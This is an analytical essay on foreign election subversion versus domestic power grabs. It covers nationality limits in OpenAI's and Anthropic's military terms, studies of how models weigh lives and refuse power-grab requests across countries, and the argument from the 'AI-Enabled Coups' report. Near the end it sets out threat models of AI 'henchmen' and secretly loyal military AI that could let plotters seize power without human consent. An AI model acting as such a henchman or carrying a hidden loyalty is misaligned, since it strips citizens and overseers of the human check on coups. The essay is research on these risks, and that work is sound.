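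Researchers try to address this by comparing each target with similar countries that nobody targeted, and the choice of comparison can change the result. Peceny (2014), in *Article Review 26*, notes that in Monten and Downes's full data, interveners who tried to build democratic institutions seemed to have considerable success, but this result became much weaker when Monten and Downes compared only similar countries. Peceny finds this approach persuasive but suspects that a broader definition of regime change might have produced a different result, since the study excludes, for example, interventions to settle civil wars.

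Levin found no evidence that the superpowers were more likely to interfere in the elections of fragile democracies than in those of established ones. In 38.4 per cent of cases, the target had the highest possible score on a standard scale of democracy. We therefore cannot use the results for coups in weak states to predict what would happen if Northland tampered with the register of a stable democracy.

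Secrecy also distorts the record. Malis and colleagues suspect that researchers are more likely to learn of a covert operation if it succeeds or fails spectacularly, so plots that failed quietly may never appear in the archives open to scholars. They also know of no systematic data on covert interventions by countries other than the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia. Secrecy can hide domestic fraud too. If Northland's officials delete their own citizens from the voter rolls and nobody finds out, experts will keep rating Northland's elections as free.

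Some cases belong in both groups. Monten and Downes's data count Chile's 1973 coup as a foreign-imposed regime change because the United States backed it, while Nord and colleagues cite Pinochet's rule as a durable dictatorship that followed a democratic breakdown. Nobody can neatly divide the harm of that dictatorship between the Chilean officers who seized power and the foreign government that encouraged them. Researchers also disagree about how to classify the 1953 overthrow of Iran's Prime Minister Mohammad Mossadegh, which the United States and Britain backed. One dataset lists it as a covert foreign regime change, but another records that Iranian officials removed him "without Foreign Support".

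The Netherlands shows how misleading the overlap can be. Germany occupied the country in 1940 and the Allies liberated it in 1945. Monten and Downes treat the liberation as a foreign-imposed regime change that restored a democratic government. V-Dem's scores record a loss and recovery of democracy, so the Netherlands counts as a turnaround. It therefore raises the recovery rate in data that people use to study domestic power grabs, even though foreign powers caused both the loss and the recovery.

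### When the country is very powerful

Perhaps the averages matter less than the worst cases. Someone who seizes control of a superpower gains nuclear weapons, enormous economic influence and an intelligence service that can subvert other countries. That endangers everybody, whereas a coup in a small state mostly harms the people who live there. On this argument, the worst domestic power grabs are worse than almost any act of foreign subversion.

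Malis and colleagues report that during the Cold War, governments the CIA had installed or propped up were in office for 20 per cent of country-years, and those the KGB had installed or propped up for another ten per cent. (A country-year is one country in one year.) Whoever controlled Washington or Moscow could therefore influence who ruled many other countries. Someone who seized power in either capital would inherit that ability without having to answer to voters at home.

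This is a strong reason to worry especially about power grabs in powerful states, but not to rank domestic acts above foreign ones. If foreign agents secretly put their own candidate in charge of a superpower, the rest of the world would face much the same danger as if a general had seized power there. The danger might even be greater, since two powerful governments could then act together. A coup in a small island state would not be a global threat, even if the plotters were local.

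The argument also doesn't assume that citizens of powerful countries matter more. Suppose a coup in a country of five million people lasts twenty years, and one in a country of 300 million lasts four. The first deprives people of self-government for 100 million person-years and the second for 1.2 billion, before we count any harm abroad. These figures are the same whatever the plotters' nationality. Each person counts equally, and the larger country's coup is worse because it affects more people.

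The chance of such a takeover matters as well as its scale. Nord and Lindberg say that a strong judiciary and long experience of democracy make breakdown less likely, and some very powerful states have both. They list the United States among recent cases where democracy declined but did not break down. Even a small chance of harm this large can justify great caution, but the same reasoning applies to a foreign plot against the same country.

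### What the record can support

A fair test would list attempts at both foreign subversion and domestic power grabs, including failures, in countries that were similar beforehand, and follow each country for the same number of years. It would also record how much foreign help each domestic plot received, since some cases belong to both groups. It would still miss secret operations and undetected fraud. Without such a test, the evidence does not support a general ranking of the two by the damage they do.

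The lasting damage in a particular case depends on how long the usurper stays, how many people live under the result, and whether courts and elections still work well enough to undo it. Secret foreign campaign money that moves a few votes in an established democracy will usually do less lasting harm than a coup at home that closes parliament and fills the courts with loyalists. But a foreign-backed coup that keeps a dictator in power for decades will do far more than a local official's fraud that a judge overturns within a month.

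Officials can also use these factors to roughly judge the risk before they act. If Northland's officials plan to delete voters from a young democracy's register, they should expect more lasting damage than from the same deletions in a country with strong courts and a long democratic history. This is true whether the young democracy is Southland or Northland itself.

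## Where AI developers' rules mention nationality

Northland's agents could now ask an AI system to predict how each Southlander will vote, find a way into the electoral register and pick the entries to delete. Whether the system helps them depends partly on its developer's rules. A refusal rule specifies which requests an AI must decline, whoever makes them. It is nationality-neutral if it applies in the same way regardless of the citizenship of the people affected, and nationality-bound if it protects only the citizens or residents of a named country.

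Developers also restrict their customers directly, through usage policies and contracts, and these restrictions may or may not depend on nationality. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the rival model Claude, have rules for the general public that don't distinguish by nationality. Both have also negotiated special terms with the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense. The published parts of those terms protect Americans, but not foreigners, from surveillance.

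### OpenAI's promise and its contract

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. It opens with "red-line principles" that OpenAI promises to uphold in all deployments. These prohibit using its models to facilitate severe harms, including persecution and mass surveillance. OpenAI also promises not to allow manipulation, targeted or large-scale exclusion, or "eroding participation in civic processes". Deleting 200,000 opposition voters from the rolls would clearly be exclusion, and the wording applies whichever country they vote in.

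This wording dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates in December 2025 and August 2026, but the changes they describe mostly concern teenagers, users' false premises and how models describe their own abilities, not the red lines.

The contract is narrower. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the department may use the system "for all lawful purposes". The clauses OpenAI published on 28 February ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information. Two days later the company announced an addition that bars intentional "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", including deliberate tracking with data bought from commercial brokers. The department also agreed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the system without a new agreement.

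"U.S. person" is a term from American surveillance law that covers permanent residents as well as citizens. It therefore includes a Dutch citizen with a green card in Ohio but not a Dutch citizen in Utrecht.

The two texts don't contradict each other, because one is a promise to the public and the other is an agreement with a customer. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the Spec includes public commitments that go beyond measurable model behaviour, such as the red-line principles. But the difference matters to foreigners. If the department used the system to monitor the messages of millions of Indonesians, it might comply with every published clause of the agreement while OpenAI broke its promise to the public.

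OpenAI has some means of preventing this. It runs the system in its own cloud, with its own safety software and security-cleared staff. It says the software covers its three red lines for military work "and others", but names only those three: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

### Anthropic's general policy and its exceptions

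Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more specific about elections. Customers may not break into election systems, interfere with vote counting, mislead voters about candidates or procedures, or use fake accounts and news outlets to hide who is behind a message. They also may not track people's movements, communications or associations without consent. None of these bans depends on nationality, so Northland would violate several of them even though the voters are Southlanders.

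However, Anthropic reserves the right to tailor its restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. Its first exceptions, announced in 2024, allowed selected agencies to carry out legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis for purposes such as combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and giving early warning of military activity. Anthropic kept its other restrictions, including those on disinformation campaigns, censorship, weapons and malicious cyber operations.

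The military later got looser terms. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the policy that applied by January 2026 permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and certain kinds of intelligence collection. But Anthropic's terms for the department had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and "mass surveillance of Americans".

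The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly defended these two limits on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence but called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he considered current systems too unreliable.

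| Text | Surveillance | Elections and deception |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | No mass surveillance of anyone | No large-scale manipulation or exclusion, and no eroding of civic participation |
| OpenAI's military contract | No domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals | No specific clause among those published |
| Anthropic's general policy | No tracking of anyone without consent | No disinformation or interference with voting |
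| Anthropic's 2024 exceptions | Agencies may analyse foreign intelligence | The ban on disinformation campaigns remains |
| Anthropic's military terms in January 2026 | No mass surveillance of Americans | Unclear from the court's description |

### Does the disinformation ban hold abroad?

A post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI, addresses the last cell of the table. In *Why is Anthropic is okay with being used for disinformation*, a citizen of the European Union noted that Anthropic spoke of only two red lines in its dealings with the military, and that disinformation was not one of them. The writer recalled an American military campaign that had spread vaccine misinformation in the Philippines, and feared a similar campaign to make Europeans accept the loss of Greenland.

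A commenter replied that the accusation was based on a mistake. Anthropic's page on government exceptions allows some foreign intelligence analysis but keeps all other restrictions, including the one on disinformation campaigns. The commenter added that being open to compromise on anything short of a red line is different from having made this compromise.

The reply to this was that Anthropic introduces the intelligence exception with "for example", so the sentence that follows might describe only one agreement, and other agreements, which the public can't read, might drop the ban.

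The defence of Anthropic is the more natural reading of the page. A company that wanted to keep the option of foreign disinformation would be unwise to list disinformation among the restrictions that remain. The ban also doesn't mention any particular audience, so it protects Filipinos and Danes as much as Americans wherever it applies.

The court's findings are better evidence for the sceptics' view than the grammar is. In 2024 Anthropic listed malicious cyber operations among the uses it still prohibited, but by January 2026 its military terms allowed offensive cyber operations. Anthropic may not regard an authorised military operation as "malicious", but a government could make the same distinction between disinformation and authorised psychological operations. The court also found that, in negotiations with the department, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions and in the end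 insisted on only two. The court's account of the talks does not list the restrictions Anthropic was willing to drop.

Anthropic has publicly promised to keep the ban for government customers, but it is unconfirmed whether its military terms do so. It is reasonable to suspect that they do not. None of these documents shows that the department used Claude for a disinformation campaign or that Anthropic agreed to one.

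### The dispute with the Department of War

The negotiations began in autumn 2025, when the department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". In January the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

In the same month American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and journalists later reported that the military had used Claude in the operation. The court record confirms much less. According to Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of its technology during an operation when speaking to a software vendor. The US District Court for the Northern District of California does not name the operation or the executive, and it could not tell from the administrative record whether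 the remark concerned Claude's abilities, the morality or legality of the task, or something else. Both sides accept that Amodei told the department Anthropic had no objection.

If this was the Venezuelan operation, Anthropic accepted the use of its model in seizing a foreign head of state. That would be consistent with its two red lines, against mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose their own targets, because the operation need not have involved either. An armed raid is different from secretly rigging a vote, and many governments had refused to recognise Maduro's 2024 re-election. But the case suggests that the two red lines allow a good deal of political intervention abroad.

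On 27 February, after Anthropic refused the new terms, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. OpenAI published its own agreement the next day.

Anthropic challenged the decisions in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws. In August the district court in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a fair process. The government said it would appeal, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*.

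In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought the designation was reasonable after Anthropic's refusal. They worried that "overly constrained" models might shut down and cause important military operations to fail. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court was likely to rehear the case.

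These cases are about what a government may do to a supplier that insists on limits. The courts did not have to decide whether those limits should also protect foreigners.

### Where the domestic limit comes from

The restriction to Americans follows American surveillance law, which OpenAI's contract cites. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the amendment did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico without a warrant.

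Congress added section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 2008. The section lets the government collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States, with help from American communications companies and without a separate warrant for each person. The government may not target Americans or anyone inside the country under this section, but it can collect Americans' messages to the foreigners it targets. The government does much of its other collection abroad under Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981. That order also restricts spying on Americans, but under different rules.

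A contract that bans only domestic surveillance of US persons therefore mostly repeats a distinction that officials already have to observe. Anthropic wanted to go further, but only for Americans. Amodei pointed out that the government can legally buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and called the practice illegal. A promise to obey the law was not enough for Amodei because, by his account, some of this surveillance is legal.

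The limit is also vague. Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, supports Anthropic's lawsuit but points out that "mass surveillance" is not a term in American law. Filming everyone who approaches the Pentagon is mass surveillance in some sense, and it is legal. Wittes considers but rejects letting Claude take part in surveillance that Congress has authorised, such as under section 702, while keeping it out of surveillance under the executive order. He argues that FISA mostly deals with communications, so a giant database of Americans' DNA or medical records could escape the ban. He suggests that Anthropic instead bar the covert bulk collection of any kind of data on Americans without a warrant or other legal process, even if the collection is lawful. This rule would be clearer, but it would still protect only Americans.

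Other democracies have set different limits. In May 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the constitution's basic rights bind German authorities wherever they act, and that the privacy of telecommunications and the freedom of the press protect foreigners abroad against German surveillance. The government had argued that basic rights did not protect foreigners in other countries. The complaint came from a group, made up mainly of foreign journalists, that objected to the German foreign intelligence service's power to intercept communications abroad.

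The German court allowed the foreign intelligence service to intercept communications in bulk, but only for defined purposes, with independent oversight and special protection for journalists and lawyers. It also accepted that a right might protect people less abroad than at home. In the terms used for Northland, foreigners have the same kind of claim against the German state as Germans do, though perhaps not one of the same weight. The ruling binds only German authorities, so it protects nobody from the NSA. But it shows that a state can recognise foreigners' rights against it and still run a foreign intelligence service.

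### The objection from abroad

Kristina Irion, who teaches information law at the University of Amsterdam, thinks the argument over the Pentagon contracts should worry everyone outside the United States. In *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?* (2026), Irion objects that the companies never debated whether mass surveillance is acceptable in itself. Even Anthropic's reservation concerned only surveillance inside the United States. If the US constitution protects only people at home and the companies copy its limits, the rest of the world becomes "a legitimate target".

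Irion argued similarly in 2009 that if American law specifically allows surveillance of international communications, we should assume that the intelligence services use that permission. Four years later Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed that the agency was collecting users' data from American internet companies on a large scale. AI makes the problem more serious because it can analyse far more material than human analysts could read.

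Other governments seem poorly prepared. European data protection law governs the transfer of personal data to the United States, but Irion doubts that American intelligence agencies still respect the safeguards that a previous president ordered. She wants binding international rules on surveillance, and in the meantime thinks the EU should demand that its citizens' data get the same protection as Americans' data. She does not want European governments to negotiate with AI companies instead, since that would reproduce the division between citizens and everyone else.

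The best defence of the domestic limit is that a government has more power over the people it watches at home. The American government can arrest, prosecute and tax people in Ohio, but it can rarely do any of this to people in Utrecht. Surveillance at home also threatens the journalists, judges and opposition politicians who keep the government in check, including in what it does abroad. A president with a file on every critic could seize power much more easily, and foreigners would then face an American government that nobody could restrain. So the limit benefits foreigners too, even though it doesn't protect their messages.

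Foreign intelligence can also protect self-government. Intercepting the communications of Northland's agents might be the only way for Southland to discover Northland's plan, and Anthropic listed uncovering covert influence campaigns among the uses for its 2024 exception. An AI that refused all surveillance of foreigners could not help with that. In practice, the department would hardly have accepted a broader limit, since it punished Anthropic for one that protected only Americans.

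This argument supports an especially strict rule at home, but it is a weaker case for having no rule abroad. A developer could allow foreign intelligence work with a defined purpose and still refuse to help collect everything about everyone, roughly as the German court requires of its own government. The practical argument explains why a company might accept a weaker limit abroad, but it doesn't show that foreigners are entitled to less protection. Amodei's own reasoning also supports a limit abroad. He wanted a limit stricter than the law because the law had failed to keep up with what AI can do to Americans. Foreigners have even less legal protection, so by this reasoning they need the company's limit more.

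### From surveillance to subversion

The limits that single out Americans concern surveillance, and none mentions elections or coups, so they are not evidence that either company thinks rigging a foreign vote is acceptable. The rules that mention elections or civic participation do not distinguish by nationality.

Surveillance matters to subversion mainly as preparation. Before Northland can delete 200,000 probable opposition voters, it has to find out who they are. If the United States were in Northland's position, its military would cross Anthropic's red line and break OpenAI's contract by using AI to build political profiles of millions of Americans from purchased data, but not by building the same profiles of Southlanders. The limit on domestic surveillance therefore makes it harder to prepare a power grab at home, but not to prepare the same kind of operation abroad.

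Wittes would narrow even the domestic protection. He thinks the ban should cover acquiring data but not analysing it, because Anthropic should aim to keep Claude out of spying on Americans rather than to regulate how the government handles data it already lawfully holds. Sorting voters by their likely choice is analysis, so under his version a government that already had the data could ask the AI to do this, even at home, unless another rule forbade it.

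Anthropic's military terms permitted offensive cyber operations, which can range from disabling an enemy's radar to falsifying a neighbouring country's electoral register. Permitting the category does not mean approving every operation in it, but the court's description of the terms includes no exception for elections.

The phrase "all lawful purposes" probably affects subversion more than the surveillance clauses do. American law treats covert action much as it treats spying. Under the National Security Act, a president may authorise secret operations to influence political conditions abroad, after signing a written finding and normally informing the intelligence committees of Congress. The same act forbids covert action intended to influence American political processes, public opinion, policies or media. A developer that agrees to all lawful purposes therefore accepts a rule on subversion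 that depends on nationality, even if the contract doesn't state that rule.

OpenAI could argue that "lawful" includes international law, including the principle of non-intervention, which Brian Egan reads as prohibiting the hacking of a foreign vote. But the clauses OpenAI has published name only American authorities, and government lawyers would probably interpret them first. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the department broke it, but OpenAI would first have to learn of the operation.

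Anthropic would be even less likely to find out. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company cannot read the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the department has it. Its usage policy limits the department by contract, but the company has no technical means of enforcing it. Irion concludes that contracts will probably fail and that only "brakes" built into the model itself would be a reliable deterrent. The most dependable safeguard against a secret operation targeting foreign voters may therefore be a model that has learned to refuse, and that refuses as readily as it would if the voters were domestic.

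## How AI models weigh people of different countries

A model whose rules ignore nationality could still apply them unevenly, for example by refusing to help rig an election in France but helping to rig one in Kenya. There seems to be no published test of exactly this. Researchers have instead measured how models rank lives in different countries, what they advise different governments to do, and whom they help to gain power. Nationality affected the answers in each kind of test, but the size and direction of the effect depended on the model and the question.

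### Exchange rates between lives

The best-known result is from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which estimated that OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

The researchers inferred that ratio from many small choices. GPT-4o never stated it, and might deny having any such preference if asked directly. Each question described two outcomes, such as saving some number of people in one country or another from a terminal illness, and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The researchers usually asked each question ten times. They also reversed the order of the options, because a nearly indifferent model often picks the same letter every time.

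They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), choosing the values that best reproduced the model's answers under this formula:

P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the cumulative standard normal curve, which turns the gap between two utilities into a probability. If there is no gap, the model picks each option half the time. If the gap equals the square root in the formula, it picks the option with higher utility about 84 per cent of the time.

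For each country, the researchers fitted a utility curve, U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the number of lives saved. The exchange rate is the number of American lives with the same utility as one Japanese life. If a is the same for both countries, this rate is e^((b_Japan − b_US)/a). If b is 2.3 higher for Japan, the rate is about ten to one when a is 1, but about three to one when a is 2. A large ratio can therefore partly reflect a model's weak response to the number of lives, as well as a strong preference for one country.

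GPT-4o's choices ranked American lives below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani lives. *frontier llm race sex exchange rates*, a forum cross-post of an analysis by the blogger Arctotherium, gives a longer ranking from the same research. Nigerians are at the top, each valued at about twenty Americans, and Americans are at the bottom, just below western Europeans. Favouritism towards the developer's own country does not explain this ranking.

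Arctotherium applied a similar method to models from 2025, but compared races, sexes and immigration statuses rather than countries. In its choices, GPT-5 gave most groups of immigrants two to three times as much weight as native-born Americans, while the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 gave native-born Americans more than four times as much weight as skilled immigrants. Because these comparisons cover people living in the United States, they are little evidence of how either model would weigh foreigners abroad.

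### How much the wording matters

In the original question, the model chooses which state of the world is preferable, not whom to save. It isn't told that the Americans will die if it chooses the Japanese patient. A critic of the study pointed out that the two options may also imply different things about the world. A report that a Nigerian has recovered from malaria is simply good news, but a report that an American has may mean there is an outbreak in the United States. A model could therefore prefer the first report without valuing Americans less.

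The critic reran the experiment with the released code and got a ratio of about six American lives to one Japanese life. When the question spelled out who would die under each option, the ratio fell to 1.7. The study's first author replied that the question was meant to compare states of the world, and that letting the model reason before answering brought the ratios much closer to one.

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's rankings stayed much the same when they translated the questions, changed the punctuation or relabelled the options. But these changes kept the meaning of the questions the same, and a ranking can stay stable while the ratios change a lot.

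The question format may matter too. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that surveys of models' cultural values gave very different results depending on whether the rating scale had a neutral option. A forced choice between two groups of patients has no neutral option, so it can make a slight leaning look like a firm preference.

The closest follow-up on 2026 models is *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, June 2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral Small 4, Qwen3-30B and two Llama models on 50 outcomes, including lives saved in seven world regions. The models chose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The broad ranking barely changed between settings, with saving lives above receiving money and receiving money above debt. But for the median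 pair of outcomes, the ratio between their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one setting as in another, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 3.68 times as large. These figures cover every kind of outcome, including money and animals, and rankings of human lives were among the least stable. The study did not re-estimate the rate between Japan and the United States.

The tenfold ratio is therefore best read as describing how GPT-4o answered one kind of question in early 2025. The ratio of 1.7 from the reworded question still suggests that nationality mattered somewhat. But choosing whom to rescue concerns the duty to help people, whereas helping to delete voters from the rolls breaches the duty not to harm them. A model could favor some nationalities when choosing whom to rescue and still refuse to help sabotage any country's election.

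### Advice to governments

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on foreign policy. Experts wrote 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, leaving blanks for the countries. Filling in the blanks produced 66,473 questions. The researchers put these to three closed models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) in December 2024, and also to Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B.

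One scenario describes foreign subversion almost exactly. A weaker state's reforms threaten a stronger state's business interests, and the model must advise the stronger state whether to stay out, intervene covertly against the regime or intervene openly. The pairs of states include the United States and Chile, Russia and Ukraine, and Britain and Argentina.

Across the intervention scenarios, the models generally recommended intervention less often to China and Russia than to the United States, Britain and India. In the two-option versions, Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate differed by more than 10 per cent between Russia and Britain. In the two-option escalation scenarios, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but no model recommended it that often to China, India or Russia.

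These results compare intervening countries rather than target countries, so they don't show whether a model protects Chileans less than Ukrainians. The intervention scenarios also include disaster relief and humanitarian aid, so a higher rate for Britain doesn't necessarily mean more support for toppling governments.

Newer models' judgments also depend on which government is involved. In *Geopolitical alignment* (July 2026), Chupilkin asked four models to rate economic and security policies, randomly naming the United States, the European Union, China or Russia as a supporter. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini rated the same policy substantially lower when China or Russia supported it. DeepSeek was the main exception. If this carries over to requests for help, a model might accept a Western official's claim to be defending an election more readily than a Russian official's.

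Developers seem to be partly responsible for such leanings. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, May 2026) compared seven openly available models before and after post-training, the stage at which a developer turns a text predictor into an assistant. The study used 28 pairs of countries and questions in English, French and Chinese. After post-training, six of the seven models had shifted towards their developer's country or region. The French model Mistral favoured France only when the question was in French, so a test in English alone could miss a bias.

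### Who gets help taking power

The test closest to the question of refusals is *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, October 2026). It tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, with requests for help with shifting power. Some users wanted to gain power without taking it from anyone, some wanted another party to lose power, and some wanted to take that party's power for themselves.

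When the requests named no countries, the models refused 3.1 per cent of harmless requests to gain power, 14.5 per cent of requests to weaken someone else, and 23.6 per cent of requests for power grabs. They refused 41.3 per cent of requests for power grabs against a whole society, but 13.8 per cent of those against an individual.

The researchers then gave the user and the target different nationalities and swapped them. Swapping the American and Chinese sides changed the average refusal rate by at most 1.7 percentage points for any type of request. But across all the countries paired with the United States, the odds that a model refused to help with a power grab were 16 per cent lower when the United States was the target than when the user was American. Swapping two neutral countries produced no bias beyond chance, and the developer's nationality made no detectable difference.

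One possible explanation for this is GPT-4o's low ranking of American lives. Another is that the models tend to protect weaker countries from stronger ones, since they also resisted helping China take power from its allies and from neutral countries. The second explanation is also incomplete, because the models showed no net bias for or against China once its rivals and the United States were included.

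An average over 24 models can also hide a large gap in one of them. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues reported in *Refusal Is Not Scored* (November 2026) that Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans but only 20 of 60 matching prompts about Americans. The prompts asked how the model would feel about, for instance, renting a room to someone with a mental illness. Gemma 3 and Mistral refused none of the prompts. All three models are small, and the prompts had nothing to do with elections, but the result shows that changing the nationality in a prompt can change whether a model answers.

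PowerBench used no requests that involved illegal or harmful means, so it did not cover coups, vote-rigging or most disinformation. The user and the target also always came from different countries, so the results cannot show whether a model treats a domestic power grab differently from foreign subversion.

### The missing experiment

An experiment based on the Northland case might fill both gaps. A researcher would write a request from an official who wants help deleting opposition voters from an electoral register, then vary only the official's country and the register's country. The refusal rates in this table are invented.

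| Who asks | France's register | Germany's register |
|---|---|---|
| A French official | 90% | 80% |
| A German official | 82% | 92% |

The model refuses 86 per cent of the requests against each electorate's register, so it protects the two electorates equally. But it refuses 91 per cent of the domestic requests and only 81 per cent of the foreign ones. A researcher who only swapped the nationalities, as Martorell and colleagues did, would compare the refusal rates for the two foreign cases, 80 and 82 per cent, and miss the ten-point gap.

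To test a model for national bias, France and Germany are a better pair than the United States and China because both hold free elections. A model that helps dissidents against a dictatorship but not against a democracy may be responding to the regime rather than to nationality. The test should also include invented countries. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which changed only the country names in accounts of international conflicts, found that models' arguments often differed even between fictional countries, so without that baseline a researcher could mistake ordinary variation for bias.

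The requests should include help with coups and disinformation campaigns, and range from blatant to borderline. A model that refuses every blatant request will show no difference between countries on those, but might still treat countries unevenly on borderline ones. Some requests should be legitimate, such as removing dead people from a voter register, to check whether the model refuses honest officials from some countries more often than others.

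Suppose the researcher wants to detect a fall in refusals from 90 per cent for domestic requests to 85 per cent for foreign ones. With the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap, the number of separate requests needed in each version is:

n = 7.85 × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 680

Matching each domestic request with a foreign version reduces the number needed. If the model refuses only the domestic version in 7 per cent of pairs and only the foreign version in 2 per cent, about 280 pairs are enough. The pairs need to describe different situations, because repeating one pair 280 times would mostly measure the model's reaction to that wording. Smaller gaps take far more requests to detect. A fall from 23.6 to 21.9 per cent, the size of the largest average difference in PowerBench, would take about 9,500 unmatched requests in each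 version.

Scoring errors can also distort the comparison. Kashif and colleagues found that their software initially missed 20 refusals because Llama's answers had a curly apostrophe in "can't". In one dataset, this error made Llama seem to refuse prompts about North Koreans only 1.15 times as often as prompts about Americans, when the true figure was 1.76. A grader who cannot see the country names should record partial help separately from refusals and rate how useful each answer is, since a model could agree to every request but give some officials much better help.

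Martorell and colleagues switched reasoning off, but many users let models reason before answering, so the researcher should too. The researcher should also report each model's results separately, because opposite biases in two models would cancel out in an average.

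## Should an AI's refusal rules ignore nationality?

A test with French and German registers could show whether a model protects some electorates better than others, but not whether it should protect them equally. That depends on why an AI should refuse to help with power grabs at all.

### The need for many hands

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give the main reason in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. Even dictators need soldiers to fight for them, officials to carry out their orders and workers to keep the economy running. They can all refuse, but a ruler who could replace them with AI systems would no longer need their consent.

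In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how refusals stop coups. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so in a crisis they try to join whichever side will win. Plotters therefore seize the radio station and announce that the army already supports them. If nobody contradicts them, even soldiers who dislike the coup may conclude that they are alone, so a small part of the army can carry out a coup. This is much harder in the United States, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

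If AI does most of the work in an operation, fewer people are in a position to expose it. As a rough illustration, suppose an operation needs 20 people, and each has a 5 per cent chance of stopping it, for instance by telling a journalist. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one stops it is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). If AI means that only three people need to know, the chance falls to 14 per cent. Real people watch what their colleagues do, so the true figures could be quite different.

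*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI henchmen" for systems that break the law whenever this serves the person they work for. A henchman may obey many laws, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit, but only while obeying is useful. Human officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders because they respect the law or fear prison. An AI can't be imprisoned, so its developer has to build in some other reason to refuse.

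This argument applies less well to foreign subversion. Northland's agents and their families will not have to live under the government they impose on Southland, so the agents have less reason to refuse than they would at home. But foreign operations have often needed local help. In Chile in 1970, for instance, the CIA depended on Chilean officers. An AI that can break into a register or pass for a local voter online makes some of this help unnecessary.

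If refusal rules are meant only to replace the human check that AI removes, they matter more at home, where that check is stronger. If they are meant to protect people's political choices, they matter at least as much abroad, because foreign voters have little other protection. I find the second purpose more convincing, since we value soldiers' reluctance to join a coup mainly because it protects the people the coup would harm.

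An AI's refusal to help with a coup also has limits, because somebody else still has to stop the plotters. Davidson points out that a plotter might need only a tenth of a country's military AI systems to be secretly loyal, provided the rest do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

### Do the proposed coup rules protect foreigners?

Forethought proposes that AI systems should follow the law and should not help anyone give other AI systems secret loyalties. It also proposes that government AI should not serve partisan interests, and that no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup. None of these rules mentions nationality, but an appendix to the report distinguishes between home and abroad in two places.

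One suggestion, which the report calls speculative, is a firm ban on autonomous weapons firing on a country's own citizens. The army could use such weapons abroad, or at home against foreign invaders and hostile AI systems. If citizens rebelled, only human soldiers could respond.

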